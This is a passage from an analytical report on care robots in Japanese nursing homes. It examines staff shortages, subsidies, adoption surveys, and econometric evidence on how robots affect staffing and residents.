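Billard also asks whether a robot is worth what it takes to build and run. Robohub's *Reimagining robotics for sustainability* (2026) gives her example of a robot that installs solar panels faster and more precisely than a person, but is made of expensive materials and has a heavy battery that needs charging every few hours. If it costs more than the clean energy is worth, its speed doesn't justify using it. By the same reasoning, a household humanoid that saves a healthy family twenty minutes of folding laundry would be hard to justify, while a machine that spares carers from back injuries would be easier to justify, whatever its shape.

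Hospitals already use simpler machines for some of the work that humanoids are now being tested on. Toyota Memorial Hospital in Japan introduced 24 Potaro transport robots with its new ward in May 2023, according to Toyota's *Bring Potaro to Medical Sites as Soon as Possible!*. In *Launch of a Partner Robot to Work Alongside Healthcare Professionals* (2025), Keio University announced a delivery service at its Tokyo hospital using FORRO, a robot made by Kawasaki, which is also developing Nurabot. The service began in the same month as Nurabot's trials.

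A hospital in Yokohama is even more like a nursing home. It has 106 beds in dementia and psychiatric wards, and takes many older patients whose symptoms make it hard to stay at home or in an ordinary facility. Staff there found it tiring to carry clean and used nappies and linen. According to a case study by Kanagawa Prefecture, the hospital chose a cart that follows a member of staff and carries up to 120 kilograms. A D1 using both arms could carry 10 kilograms. The cart cannot load itself or open a cupboard, but the hospital needed help with the weight.

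The same reasoning favours hoists and bed sensors. A hoist lifts a resident in a sling under a carer's control, so it does not need to detect whether the resident is frightened. A sensor monitors a bed all night, while a humanoid on its rounds checks each resident only briefly. Japanese care homes already buy sensors far more often than machines with arms.

### The humanoid makers' reply

Makers of humanoids reply that a set of single-purpose devices cannot replace a general helper. Bram Vanderborght, a Belgian roboticist, has robots at home that vacuum and mop, mow the lawn and clean windows. The vacuum cleaner cannot get upstairs by itself, and if he forgets to open a door, that room stays dirty. Vanderborght understands why people want one machine that does everything, but he expects progress to be gradual and does not expect a universal assistant soon. A nursing home with ten devices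 would have ten chargers and ten maintenance contracts, and staff would still carry things from one device to another.

The makers also argue that one platform can share advances across many tasks. Agility expects data from its factory robots to help it develop the skills that later ones will need. Better software for a single-purpose device improves only one job. Research on care offers some support for this argument. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) used one training method both to move a ball into a box in simulation and to have a humanoid lift a mannequin from a bed into a wheelchair. The tasks were trained separately, however, so only the method carried over, not the skill.

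Robots with different bodies may also be able to share advances. Billard's laboratory has developed a way to turn a task demonstrated by a person into a general movement strategy and adapt it to robots with different mechanical structures. EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* suggests that this could make robots quicker to deploy. If it works widely, an arm on a wheeled base could benefit from what a humanoid learns, and vice versa. Agility expects to add lighter, smaller and more dexterous robots for homes and shops, so its household customers would not be buying the same machine as its factory customers.

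The makers have a stronger case with small jobs that nobody will ever build a special device to do, such as picking up a dropped cup, opening the curtains, moving a chair out of the way or finding a pair of glasses. Each takes no more than a minute or two, but together they take up a good part of a carer's shift, and they vary too much for a cart or a hoist. A robot with hands might do them all. Whether that would justify the price depends on how much work is left once cheaper machines are cleaning the floors, making deliveries and lifting people.

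### Where the views part

Five disagreements separate these views from one another and from the view that nursing homes come first.

- How much the labour shortage matters. Agility points to unfilled jobs in factories and warehouses, Kawasaki to missing nurses, and O'Brien to a lack of home care aides. A shortage favours nursing homes only if it is worse there, or makes their managers readier to pay for an imperfect robot.
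- What past buying shows. Supporters of simpler machines see the sensors in Japanese homes as a sign of what managers want. Supporters of humanoids can answer that managers bought what was on sale, and that nobody had yet offered them a useful machine with hands.
- What humanoids will be able to do, and how soon. Agility expects skills from factories to lead eventually to homes. Billard's work on hands and touch suggests that tasks involving a resident's body may remain out of reach for longer than progress with crates or laundry would imply.
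- Whether the cost makes sense. The answer depends on how many hours a day the robot works, how much human help it needs and what cheaper machine could do the same job. Nursing homes have an advantage in sharing a robot, but hire companies could take much of it away.
- What governments will support. Japan's target of 10 million AI-driven robots by 2040 covers workplaces in general, so it could help factories as much as care. Subsidies for care facilities would favour nursing homes, as would rules that let a home with robots employ fewer staff. If the money covers any useful equipment, homes may spend it on sensors.

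## Whether staff shortages lead nursing homes to buy robots

The claim that nursing homes will buy humanoids before hotels and factories do depends heavily on how short-staffed the homes are. The argument has four steps.

1. The working-age population shrinks while the number of people who need care grows.
2. Nursing homes cannot find enough carers, and posts stay empty.
3. Each hour of work that a machine saves becomes worth more to such a home than to an employer with plenty of applicants.
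4. The home therefore buys robots early, while they are still too slow or too expensive for other employers.

Japanese statistics strongly support the claims about population and unfilled jobs. The claim that managers respond by buying robots is harder to show, because a short-staffed home can also raise pay, recruit abroad or close beds.

### How many carers Japan expects to need

According to Japan's health ministry, the country had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 and will need 2.40 million in fiscal 2026 and 2.72 million in fiscal 2040. Many of them work part-time, so the 570,000 extra workers needed between 2022 and 2040 amount to about 430,000 full-time jobs. The ministry expects the total need to grow from 1.63 million to 2.06 million full-time equivalents over that period.

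The projection starts with local plans. The law requires every municipality to draw up a care insurance plan every three years (Moriyama and Kakinuma, 2024, *The Ninth Insured Long-Term Care Service Plans*). In it, the municipality forecasts how much of each service people will use, which helps it set insurance premiums. In Ehime Prefecture, for example, municipalities apply population forecasts to the current number of users of each service, then adjust the result for local needs identified through surveys and for the expected effects of their own policies. Prefectures work out how many care workers these services would require, and the ministry adds up the prefectures' figures.

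The 570,000 is therefore not a forecast of unfilled jobs, which would also require an estimate of how many people will be willing to do the work in 2040. It includes workers for home visits and day centres, so only some of the extra workers would be for nursing homes.

These projections change with each round of plans. In the previous round, the ministry put the need in 2040 at 2.80 million, 80,000 more than it does now. It also expected Japan to need 2.33 million care workers in fiscal 2023. According to a ministry guide for local governments, the actual number that year was about 2.126 million, after the first fall since the insurance began. Japan therefore had about 200,000 fewer care workers than projected. Some people probably went without care or got less of it, and some of the plans may have overestimated demand. Either way, the care system can keep working with fewer workers than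 the projected need.

The shortage will also develop differently from place to place. The health ministry's *Review Panel on Service Provision for 2040* (2025) describes three patterns in demand for care. Demand is already falling in some mountainous and depopulating areas. In big cities it is rising fast and will keep rising after 2040, while in most other places it will rise for a time and then fall. A home in a depopulating area that is short of carers today may run short of residents before a new robot wears out. If shortages do lead homes to buy robots, this will most likely happen in large cities.

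### Empty posts in nursing homes

*On the 2025 Survey of Staffing in Special Nursing Homes* (Mizokawa, 2026) reports that Japan had 4.07 openings per applicant in care jobs in October 2025, compared with 1.10 across all occupations. The care figure was nearly four times the average, while Eggleston and colleagues report that it was about twice the average in the late 2010s.

Mizokawa works for the Welfare and Medical Service Agency (WAM), a public body that lends to care homes. WAM surveyed non-profit operators of *tokuyo* homes in November and December 2025. About a quarter replied, covering 935 homes. Of these homes, 64.0 percent said they were short of direct care staff, by an average of 5.5 people. A year earlier, a larger share were short (69.0 percent), but by an average of only 3.6 people. Averaged over all the homes in each survey, the shortage grew from about 2.5 people per home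 to 3.5.

The average home had about 48 full-time-equivalent care staff, according to WAM's *Results of the 2025 Survey on Staffing in Special Nursing Homes* (2026), so a home that is 5.5 people short has about a tenth fewer staff than its manager wants. The law requires one carer or nurse for every three residents, or 32 for a home with the survey's average of 96 places. Most homes that report a shortage are probably well above that minimum.

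Recruiting is still hard. In fiscal 2024, only 23.5 percent of homes hired as many experienced or mid-career staff as planned, and only 15.7 percent hired as many new graduates as planned. Of the short-staffed homes, 77.9 percent blamed lower pay than in other industries, up from 65.7 percent a year earlier. Pay in care is close to the legal minimum. Hourly-paid care workers in nursing homes earned an average of ¥965 in 2017, when the average minimum wage was ¥902. When the minimum rose by ¥66 to ¥1,121 in fiscal 2025, 90.6 percent of the homes raised pay or planned to, and more than half of those included permanent staff as well as part-timers.

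### A model of ageing and automation

The best-known theory linking ageing to robots comes from two economists, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*. In their model, middle-aged and younger people do the manual work of production, and older people do support work. Machines can do some of the manual tasks but not others. Where a machine can do the task, a firm uses it if

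$$\frac{W}{A} > P_M$$

Here $W$ is the wage of the middle-aged workers, $A$ is how much a worker gets done compared with a machine in the same time, and $P_M$ is the cost of renting the machine. The left side is what the firm would pay people to do one machine's work. If that is more than the machine costs, the firm automates.

For example, Charm Care puts an hour of staff time at ¥1,700. If a carer folds laundry three times as fast as a robot ($A$ = 3), the home should use the robot only if it costs less than about ¥570 an hour. A 10 percent pay rise would lift that limit to about ¥620, while doubling the robot's speed would lift it to about ¥1,130. On these numbers, better robots would increase adoption far more than any likely rise in wages.

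Ageing makes middle-aged workers scarcer, which raises their wages and makes machines worthwhile in more industries. Higher wages also make it more profitable to invent new machines. In the model, the response to ageing is largest in industries that depend heavily on middle-aged workers and whose tasks are easy to automate.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether ageing countries adopt more industrial robots, using data from 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 or over to people aged 21 to 55. Ageing alone explained about 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. A 10-percentage-point rise in the ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, a large effect given that the average increase over the period was 3.

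Countries with many robots might attract or lose migrants, which would change their age structure. To rule this out, the two economists predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1985, and found much the same relationship between ageing and robot adoption. Adoption also followed current and expected ageing, not past ageing, as we would expect if firms plan ahead.

This is good evidence that ageing speeds up automation in factories, but much weaker evidence about nursing homes. The researchers left Japan out of the cross-country analysis because it had changed how it counted robots, which made its figures hard to compare over time. They also stress that automation in services does not explain their result. They found no similar effect of ageing on technologies that help workers without replacing them, such as computers.

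### Why nursing homes may respond less than factories

Care depends heavily on middle-aged workers, which should encourage automation, but machines can do few care tasks. If a robot cannot bathe residents, neither high wages nor a staff shortage gives a nursing home reason to buy it for that job.

Humanoids could fill care assistants' posts sooner than care workers' posts, but shortages of care workers are much more common. Of the short-staffed homes in WAM's survey, 98.5 percent were short of care workers, by an average of four, while only 19.6 percent were short of care assistants. Care assistants do much the same housekeeping that supporters want humanoids to start with.

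Supporters can answer that care workers do many of these tasks too, especially in the 35.6 percent of homes that employ no assistants. A robot that took over the laundry would give those workers more time for residents. It might help most at night, since about a third of the short-staffed homes said they particularly wanted to recruit night-only staff. But the home would have to reorganise its shifts so that workers could use the minutes saved on laundry to bathe or feed residents, and those minutes may not be enough to cover the work of a missing carer.

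Nursing homes also differ from factories because their prices are fixed. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, wages rise until every employer who is willing to pay the going rate can hire. Scarcity in the model means a high wage, and firms automate because they have to pay it. A *tokuyo* cannot raise its prices to cover higher pay, so wages stay low, posts stay empty, and the manager has less reason to automate than a factory owner who faces rising wages. Fixed prices also leave little money to invest. In fiscal 2024, 43.4 percent of the homes in WAM's survey made a loss.

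One reply is that a home that cannot hire should compare the robot with the cost of leaving the post empty, which is higher than the wage. To avoid empty posts, homes that found permanent staff through recruitment agencies paid an average of ¥3.48 million in fees in fiscal 2024. ZEALS's D1 humanoid costs ¥5 million, which is less than a year and a half of fees at that rate.

Closing a bed can cost even more. The homes that used agencies took in an average of ¥537 million a year, or about ¥5.6 million a place if they had 96 places each. Some of that income may come from other services, and an empty bed saves some costs. Still, if a robot kept one bed open, the income from that bed could cover much of the robot's price in a year.

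The reply holds only if the robot can do the missing worker's job. If a home closed a bed because it had no one to lift and wash the resident, a D1 that carries trays would not let it reopen the bed. The home also needs enough money to buy the robot. Among homes with no care robots, 85.8 percent gave the purchase price as a reason, while 15.9 percent saw no need for one. Shortages may well leave managers wanting robots they cannot afford.

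### Pay, migrants and empty beds

Japanese policymakers have long treated robots as one of several remedies for staff shortages. Vogt and Koenig list robotic devices along with recruiting carers from Southeast Asia and bringing more women and older people into care work. Robots become less urgent if any of these other measures works.

Higher pay is the most direct way to ease the shortage. A single home can do little to raise wages, but the government can increase the care fees it pays homes. In fiscal 2026 it planned to raise these fees by 2.03 percent, nearly all of it for pay, which Mizokawa expects to allow rises of up to ¥19,000 a month per worker. Giving the full amount to all 48 care staff in an average home would cost about ¥11 million a year, more than the price of two D1s. Carers attracted or kept by higher pay can also do the tasks that no robot can manage.

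It is less clear whether higher pay would end the shortage. Of the homes that lost staff in fiscal 2024, 56.1 percent said that some had left for other jobs in care, so a home that raises pay may just take staff from another. A national rise could draw people from shops and factories, but those employers are short of workers too and can raise pay faster. Mizokawa thinks this is why more homes now blame their low wages. When the workforce is shrinking, better pay determines which employers go short, but some will go short at any wage. This is the strongest reason to expect employers somewhere in the economy to use robots, though not necessarily nursing homes.

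The share of nursing homes that employ workers from abroad rose from 44.9 percent in WAM's 2021 survey to 65.1 percent in 2025. Those homes had about six foreign workers each, slightly more than the 5.5 people the average short-staffed home was missing. After training, these workers can dress, feed and lift residents, which gives them a great advantage over today's humanoids.

American evidence suggests that a shortage of workers encourages employers to buy machines, and that migration can delay this. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite a study which found that farms brought in mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that were easier to mechanise after the United States stopped admitting Mexican seasonal farm workers known as *braceros*. Another study they cite found that metal plants automated more in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants. However, unlike the farms, which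 could buy harvesters that did the job, nursing homes cannot yet buy a robot that can do a carer's job.

Hiring foreign staff also has limits. Among homes with no foreign staff, 54.0 percent cited the cost of housing and qualifications, and 48.2 percent said they could not provide the training. The most common visa for these workers lets them stay at most five years, and only 28.3 percent of homes with experience of foreign staff saw long service as an advantage of hiring them. Managers who have to recruit and train new people every few years may still want a machine they can keep for longer.

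Nursing homes have used robots alongside foreign workers rather than choosing between them. In 2017, 20.8 percent of the homes with robots employed foreign workers, compared with 14.3 percent of those without, according to Eggleston and colleagues. They found no evidence that the robots caused the difference. Some managers may be more willing to try both, or the same staff shortage may push homes towards both.

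A home can also take fewer residents. Of the short-staffed homes, 7.7 percent were limiting admissions to the nursing home, and others were limiting attached services such as day care. The share considering cutting back or closing was 8.4 percent, the highest since WAM began asking. It was 10.3 percent in areas outside the main cities and only 3.5 percent in the largest cities. Where demand is falling, closing a wing may make more sense than buying a robot to keep it open. In cities the need for places is growing, so empty beds mean longer waits for families, and governments have more reason to pay for anything that keeps beds in use.

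### Too short of staff to bring in a robot

A staff shortage can also make it harder for a home to adopt robots. Someone has to choose the robot, train colleagues and change the routine, and the homes with the most to gain have the fewest people to do it. When WAM asked homes what hindered them from improving how they worked, 56.4 percent said they had no staff to spare and 50.5 percent said they had no time. One manager wrote that it is hard to benefit from such improvements without enough people.

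Nursing assistants interviewed for *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* said they lacked the time and space to learn new technology. One said that at the end of the day there was "almost no real free time". Each assistant was also responsible for particular residents whom colleagues did not know well. These residents were difficult to hand over, which would make it hard to release an assistant for training.

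Homes that adopt robots look more well organised than desperate for staff. Tosaka, Funada and Goto found that adoption in Japan was more common among providers that were large, had younger staff or already used other digital equipment. The odds of having a care robot were 61 percent higher where the provider had appointed a supervisor for employment management. These findings fit the idea that spare capacity matters, but they do not rule out the possibility that shortages lead homes to buy robots. Large homes also report staff shortages more often than the smallest ones, and a home that looks well staffed now may have been short of staff before it bought its robots.

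The time problem may also be temporary, because most of the work of introducing a robot comes at the start, and the robot keeps saving time afterwards. If staff spend 100 hours learning to use a robot that then saves an hour a day, they recover that time in just over three months. When WAM asked homes without robots why they had none, 14.7 percent said they had no time to look into it, far fewer than cited the price. That figure may understate the problem, since looking into a robot takes less time than learning to use one.

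### Shortage or subsidy

Japanese nursing homes might be buying care robots because they lack staff, or because the government pays much of the bill. These explanations are hard to separate, partly because the shortage is one reason the subsidies exist. A national shortage could therefore lead to more robots even if no manager would buy one at full price. But then the number of robots would depend on the subsidy budget, and countries with similar shortages but no subsidies would not see the same increase.

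The most direct comparison comes from Eggleston and colleagues' data on 857 nursing homes in 2017, in which planned subsidies predicted robot adoption better than staff shortages did. Overall, 26 percent of homes had a robot, and homes were more likely to have one in prefectures that planned to subsidise more robots. The likelihood was about nine percentage points higher with the average level of planned subsidies than with none. The local ratio of care job openings to applicants did not predict adoption, and reports of a carer shortage from other homes nearby did not clearly predict it either.

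This evidence is not conclusive. Municipalities ask homes about their plans before proposing how many robots to subsidise, so some of the money may have gone to areas where homes already wanted robots. The estimates for local shortages are also imprecise, and if nearly every area is short of carers, comparing areas will miss much of the effect.

Some managers' comments to WAM are consistent with the data. One home had no robots because it had missed out on a subsidy. Another could not pay the full price up front and wait for a partial government refund. A third could not afford any equipment without public money, and was using what it received to buy a few sensor beds each year.

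A lottery in one Japanese prefecture offers a cleaner test. In 2021 the prefecture drew lots to decide which care facilities could receive a robot subsidy, and 72 of 200 won. Winners and losers had similar staffing beforehand, so any later difference in how many bought robots should come from the subsidy. If most of the losers had bought robots anyway, that would be strong evidence that they bought them out of need. *Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care* uses the draw to study staffing instead, and treats winning as a proxy for having a robot. In the first year, the number of care workers at winning homes fell by about one relative to losing homes, and the gap then narrowed. To learn what drives adoption, researchers would need both groups' purchase records.

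The same records could show whether shortages matter once money is available. If they do, winners in places with many unfilled care jobs should take up the subsidy more often than winners elsewhere. Similarly, if a prefecture ended its subsidy and short-staffed homes kept buying robots at full price while others stopped, the shortage would explain much of why they buy robots.

Researchers could also look for sudden changes in the supply of carers while subsidies stayed the same, such as when a new warehouse hired away a town's care workers or visa rules tightened. If the homes that lost the most staff bought more robots, that would support the shortage argument. If they instead relied on overtime and closed beds, that would suggest that the robots on sale could not yet replace the lost staff.

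## What Japanese nursing homes have bought and what it changed

Japanese nursing homes have bought a good deal of care technology, whether because of staff shortages or subsidies. Most of it keeps records or monitors beds. Equipment that helps carers lift people is much less common, and homes that own it stop using it far more often.

### What the homes own

The health ministry sent a survey to 19,606 care services of 22 kinds between September and November 2025 and received 6,875 replies, a response rate of 35 percent. The adoption rates below use only the 4,502 replies from a random sample. The other replies came from services that the ministry added because they claim certain insurance payments, many of which depend on using technology. The last column includes these services too.

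| Equipment | Residential and overnight services that have it | Home-visit services that have it | Owners that no longer use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-record software | 56.4% | 29.2% | 0.3% |
| Monitoring equipment | 47.2% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Staff intercoms and similar | 22.3% | 15.0% | 4.7% |
| Transfer aids | 15.8% | 2.4% | 18.7% |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 0.3% | 11.8% |
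| Communication devices | 2.9% | 0.7% | 18.8% |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 0.3% | 12.8% |

Monitoring equipment has spread quickly since fiscal 2022, when 30.0 percent of residential services had it. But 32.9 percent of services with the equipment said they could monitor all their residents individually, while 52.1 percent could monitor only some of them. The share of Japanese care beds with a sensor is therefore well below 47 percent.

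Among *tokuyo*, 90.5 percent had at least one device of some kind, compared with 85.3 percent of *roken* rehabilitation homes and 59.8 percent of dementia group homes. This fits the prediction that larger homes buy first. The rates may all be a little high, because managers had to download a spreadsheet, fill it in and upload it to a website, and those at homes with little technology are less likely to have bothered.

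### Home-visit agencies and private homes

Monitoring equipment is about fifteen times as common in residential services as in home-visit services, and transfer aids are more than six times as common. These figures don't prove that care technology reaches nursing homes before private homes, because the home-visit respondents answered for the agencies they run, not for the households their carers visit. The figures therefore leave out equipment that families install themselves, such as a sensor a daughter puts under her father's mattress.

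The ministry also left out businesses that rent or sell care equipment under the insurance, which is one way such equipment gets into people's homes. A home-visit agency has little reason to buy a bed sensor for a client it sees for an hour a day, since it may have nobody to answer the alarm at night. A fair test would compare how many older people with the same level of need have a sensor or a hoist at home and in nursing homes. Until someone does that, the gap between 47.2 and 3.1 percent is evidence about where professional carers have equipment to work with, but only weak evidence that nursing homes come before private homes.

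### Why a second survey gives different figures

The Care Work Foundation, which surveys Japanese care employers every year, reported in 2025 that 66.7 percent had bed sensors and 9.1 percent had transfer aids. The sensor figure must describe residential homes, because the foundation also surveys home-visit and day-care services, and too few of those own sensors for the overall share to reach two-thirds. The foundation found more sensors and fewer transfer aids than the ministry did.

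The mix of homes could explain the higher figure for sensors. The ministry groups *tokuyo* with group homes, short-stay services and small neighbourhood centres, which own less equipment. A sample with more large nursing homes would therefore contain more sensors, but it should also contain more transfer aids.

The wording of the questions probably matters too. The ministry defines monitoring equipment as a system with sensors and an outside connection, but a manager might count a simple mat with a buzzer as a bed sensor. The ministry also puts powered suits and free-standing machines into one category of transfer aid, while the foundation has counted them separately in the past. In the foundation's 2017 survey, which Eggleston and colleagues analysed, 4.7 percent of nursing homes had a wearable aid, 3.3 percent had a free-standing one and 7.7 percent had at least one of the two. If the 9.1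 percent covers only one type, the two surveys' results are closer than they look.

They do agree on the order, and the foundation's figures go back further. In 2017 it found monitoring devices in 14.9 percent of nursing homes. By 2025 the share with bed sensors was more than four times that, while the share with transfer aids had barely moved from 7.7 percent. Changes in the questions and the sample could explain some of this difference, but hardly all of it. Both kinds of equipment were on sale throughout, and homes could get subsidies for either.

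### What owners give up

Owners have given up transfer aids about ten times as often as monitoring equipment. The extra services make the rate for monitoring equipment too low, because a home that claims a payment for using sensors is very unlikely to have stopped using them. But the distortion is small. Of the 2,769 owners of monitoring equipment, 1,267 were in the random sample. Even if all 49 that had given it up were in that sample, the rate would be 3.9 percent.

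Of the 191 services that had bought communication devices, the category that includes talking robots, 36 (18.8 percent) had abandoned them. The sample is small, but the result is a poor sign for humanoids. Lifting people and talking to them are two of the main jobs that makers propose for humanoids in care, and homes have abandoned transfer aids and communication devices more often than other types of machine.

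Bathing aids are an exception. Only 2.7 percent of owners have given them up, although they cost far more than transfer aids and also touch the resident's body. One likely reason is that a bathing machine stays in the bathroom and residents come to it, usually in a fixed order, so staff can plan the morning around it. By contrast, carers have to fetch a free-standing transfer aid, or put on a suit, for a lift that two of them could do by hand in a minute. If this is right, setup time is a bigger problem for transfer aids than physical contact.

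Managers' accounts support this. When the ministry asked why they had bought transfer aids, 94.1 percent said they wanted to reduce the strain on staff, and 83.9 percent said the aids had done so. More efficient work was a goal for 53.5 percent, but only 38.8 percent noticed a gain. Similarly, 51.2 percent hoped to recruit or keep staff, but only 28.7 percent saw an effect. With monitoring equipment, by contrast, 78.2 percent wanted efficiency and 66.8 percent said they got it. Transfer aids seem to reduce physical strain on carers without saving them much time.

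The abandonment rate may include machines that were useful, since a home can stop using one when it wears out or when the resident who needed it dies. About four-fifths of owners still use their transfer aids, so the aids are not a general failure.

### Fewer rounds, but the same night staff

Monitoring equipment has changed how homes work at night. Of the 2,705 services still using it, 40.4 percent had replaced fixed rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, 35.8 percent made rounds less often and 20.8 percent checked fewer residents or areas. A quarter had not changed their rounds.

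Only 90 of them, or 3.3 percent, had cut the number of staff on duty at night, although sensors have saved staff a lot of walking. Even this share may be high for ordinary homes, because it includes the extra services, which are more eager to use technology than most.

Sensors that save time at night don't necessarily let a home cut staff, because the law sets a minimum number of night staff and a sensor cannot help a resident to the toilet. If three people cover a building and sensors save each of them an hour, the home gains three hours of staff time but still needs someone on every floor. Many homes were already short of staff and would rather spend the saved time on residents, or let staff take their breaks. A robot can also be useful every night without replacing anyone, so a sales pitch that depends on cutting staff is likely to disappoint the buyer.

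### Why some services have bought nothing

The ministry also questioned 1,292 services that had none of the main types of device. Many were home-visit and day-care services, so the results do not describe nursing homes alone. Purchase cost put off 67.9 percent of the 1,292 services, and running costs put off 48.8 percent. Fewer cited the need to train staff and reorganise the work (36.1 percent) or the difficulty of choosing a suitable device (32.1 percent). Worries about safety (15.6 percent) and reluctance to use technology (8.0 percent) were much less common.

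Money was only part of the explanation. Two-thirds of these services had never applied for a subsidy, and about half of those said this was because there was no device they wanted. Separately, 27.9 percent of all the services without devices said that nothing on sale suited the way they work.

A humanoid with hands might be the missing product, but 29.3 percent said they had no problem that called for technology, and a manager who sees no use for a bed sensor may see none for a humanoid either. It would help to ask these managers which task they would hand over first and then see whether any robot can do it.

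### Using subsidies to measure the effect of robots

Homes that buy robots differ from homes that don't, which makes it hard to tell what the robots changed. In the 2017 survey, homes with a robot had an average of 47.7 care workers, compared with 40.4 in homes without one. But the homes with robots were also larger, and they were more likely to have a human resources manager and to be improving pay to keep staff. Any of these differences could explain the extra workers.

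Eggleston and colleagues first looked at how each characteristic of a home was related to having robots, holding the others constant. Homes trying to raise wages were about nine percentage points more likely to have a robot, and homes with a human resources manager were about seven points more likely. Among other equipment, wheelchair scales, which weigh residents in their chairs, had the strongest link to robots. Homes that owned one were 15 points more likely to have a robot. Homes with more residents at the highest level of need also had more robots, but that link weakened once the economists accounted for the homes' other equipment.

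To separate the effect of robots from the effect of good management, the economists needed an instrumental variable, which is something that led some homes to buy robots but was otherwise unrelated to their staffing. They used the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017 divided by its number of nursing homes, which ranged from zero to 1.16 and averaged 0.21. The idea is that two similar homes on either side of a prefectural border have different chances of a subsidy, for reasons that have little to do with either home. If those on the side with more planned subsidies per home have more staff, the robots are a likely cause.

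The method has two steps. The first equation predicts which homes have a robot:

$$\text{Robot}_{jk} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 S_k + \alpha_2 Z_j + \alpha_3 P_k + \mu_{jk}$$

Here $j$ is the home, $k$ is its prefecture and $S_k$ is the number of subsidised robots planned per home. $Z_j$ stands for the home's own characteristics, such as its residents' needs, its equipment and its management. $P_k$ stands for those of the prefecture, such as income, unemployment and the number of older people. The last term is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The second equation uses the predicted value, marked with a hat, in place of the home's actual choice:

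$$\log(\text{Staff}_{jk}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \widehat{\text{Robot}}_{jk} + \beta_2 Z_j + \beta_3 P_k + \varepsilon_{jk}$$

The number of interest is $\beta_1$, the effect of having a robot on staff numbers.

In the first step, one more planned robot per home raised the chance of having a robot by 43 percentage points. In the second step, the estimated effect of having a robot, $\beta_1$, was 0.278 for care workers and 0.388 for nurses. The economists interpreted this as about 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses.

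All of this growth was among non-regular staff, who work part-time or on temporary contracts and receive fewer benefits. The number of regular care workers fell slightly, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. Robots also made managers 26 percentage points less likely to describe keeping staff as a problem, which is a big change given that only about a third described it that way in the first place.

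The survey counted staff rather than hours worked, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would appear to have added staff even if residents got no more care. Eggleston and colleagues accept that total working time may not have changed. They also found that nurses' monthly pay was about a quarter lower in homes with robots, and suggest that nurses may have been working fewer night shifts.

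### How far to trust the staffing results

A 28 percent increase would mean about 12 more care workers in an average home with 42, and in 2017 the robot was most likely a bed sensor. When the economists compared similar homes and left the subsidies out of the analysis, those with robots had only 3 to 8 percent more staff.

They attribute the gap to homes with hidden recruiting problems, which buy robots because they cannot find people. These homes have fewer staff than they want, which lowers average staffing among homes with robots and hides some of the benefit. This explanation is plausible, and the result holds up to several checks, including using the previous year's subsidy plans and excluding the *roken*.

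With a single instrument, $\beta_1$ equals the effect of planned subsidies on staffing divided by their effect on robot purchases. Multiplying the estimate of $\beta_1$, 0.278, by the effect on purchases, 0.428, gives about 0.119, so one more planned robot per home went with roughly 12 percent more care workers. But the average prefecture planned only 0.21 robots per home. Compared with planning none, that corresponds to 2.5 percent more care workers, or about one more per home, and to nine more homes in every hundred with a robot. The estimate depends on attributing the whole staffing difference to those nine homes, which works out to about twelve more care workers in each.

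Any other difference between prefectures is multiplied in the same way. If generous prefectures had half a care worker more per home for some unrelated reason, half of the estimated effect would disappear. This could happen because subsidy plans partly follow what homes already want. If many homes in a prefecture were expanding, the prefecture might have planned for more robots while the homes hired more staff.

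The estimate also depends on what the economists hold constant. The effect on care workers was slightly negative and not distinguishable from zero before they adjusted for the number of residents at each level of need, and 28 percent afterward. The adjustment is sensible because it stops the method from comparing small homes with large ones. But if subsidies had gone to homes more or less at random, large and small homes would have been equally likely to get them, and adjusting for size would have made little difference.

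An earlier version of the work used the same year's data and the same kind of instrument but reached different conclusions. The abstract in Stanford HAI's *The Impact of Robots on Staffing in Nursing Homes* (2020), which announces a talk by Eggleston and Lee, reports little effect on overall staffing or wages, and higher turnover among regular care workers. The newer version reports large staffing gains and fewer problems retaining staff, although the change in turnover is too small to be statistically clear. Such a large change between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact size of either result.

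The shift towards non-regular staff is a more robust finding. It appears in both versions, and both with and without the adjustment for residents. Results from the prefectural lottery for robot subsidies are also evidence against a large increase in staff. Overall, the evidence suggests that robots have not caused mass job losses in nursing homes, but it is too weak to establish that they bring in a dozen extra carers.

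Repeating the 2017 study with newer data doesn't work. Eggleston and colleagues tried this for 2018, but by then so many prefectures had introduced subsidies that the differences between them no longer predicted which nursing homes bought robots.

### Effects on residents

Three of the same economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, then ran their own surveys of nursing homes in early 2020 and 2022, asking which robots each home had and which tasks the robots did. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024) reports that employment and retention rose in homes that adopted robots. The increases were clearest for non-regular care workers and in homes that adopted monitoring robots. As robots took on a larger share of the tasks they were built for, care workers spent more of their effort on what the economists call "human touch" tasks.

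They also looked at the residents, which the 2017 data did not allow. Homes with robots used fewer restraints, such as belts or rails that keep a person in a bed or chair, and their residents had fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores from lying too long in one position. A plausible explanation is that carers have less reason to restrain residents when an alarm will sound if they start to get up, and more time to turn them over when there are fewer unnecessary rounds to make.

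*Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a commentary from the American technology think tank ITIF, reports that productivity and revenue were also 2 percent higher after homes adopted robots. The 2017 study found no clear effect on revenue growth, as one would expect of homes that are already full and cannot set their own prices.

In a later summary of the research, Lee and colleagues report that mobility robots, which help residents move about by themselves, were associated with more falls. They think frail people may get into difficulty when they use new equipment to be more active. If so, the falls result partly from a benefit, because residents who walk more have more chances to fall. Comparing falls per hour of walking would show whether the robots are dangerous or residents are simply walking more. Another possible explanation is that homes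 buy mobility robots because their residents are already unsteady.

The improvements, like the findings on falls, are associations and do not prove cause. The economists accounted for the size, management and location of the homes, but a manager who starts trying to reduce the use of restraints may well buy sensors in the same year. The two surveys were also taken before and after the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted staffing and care. A stronger test would be to install sensors in some wings of a home several months before the others and count restraints and ulcers in each.

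### Robots that made work for the staff

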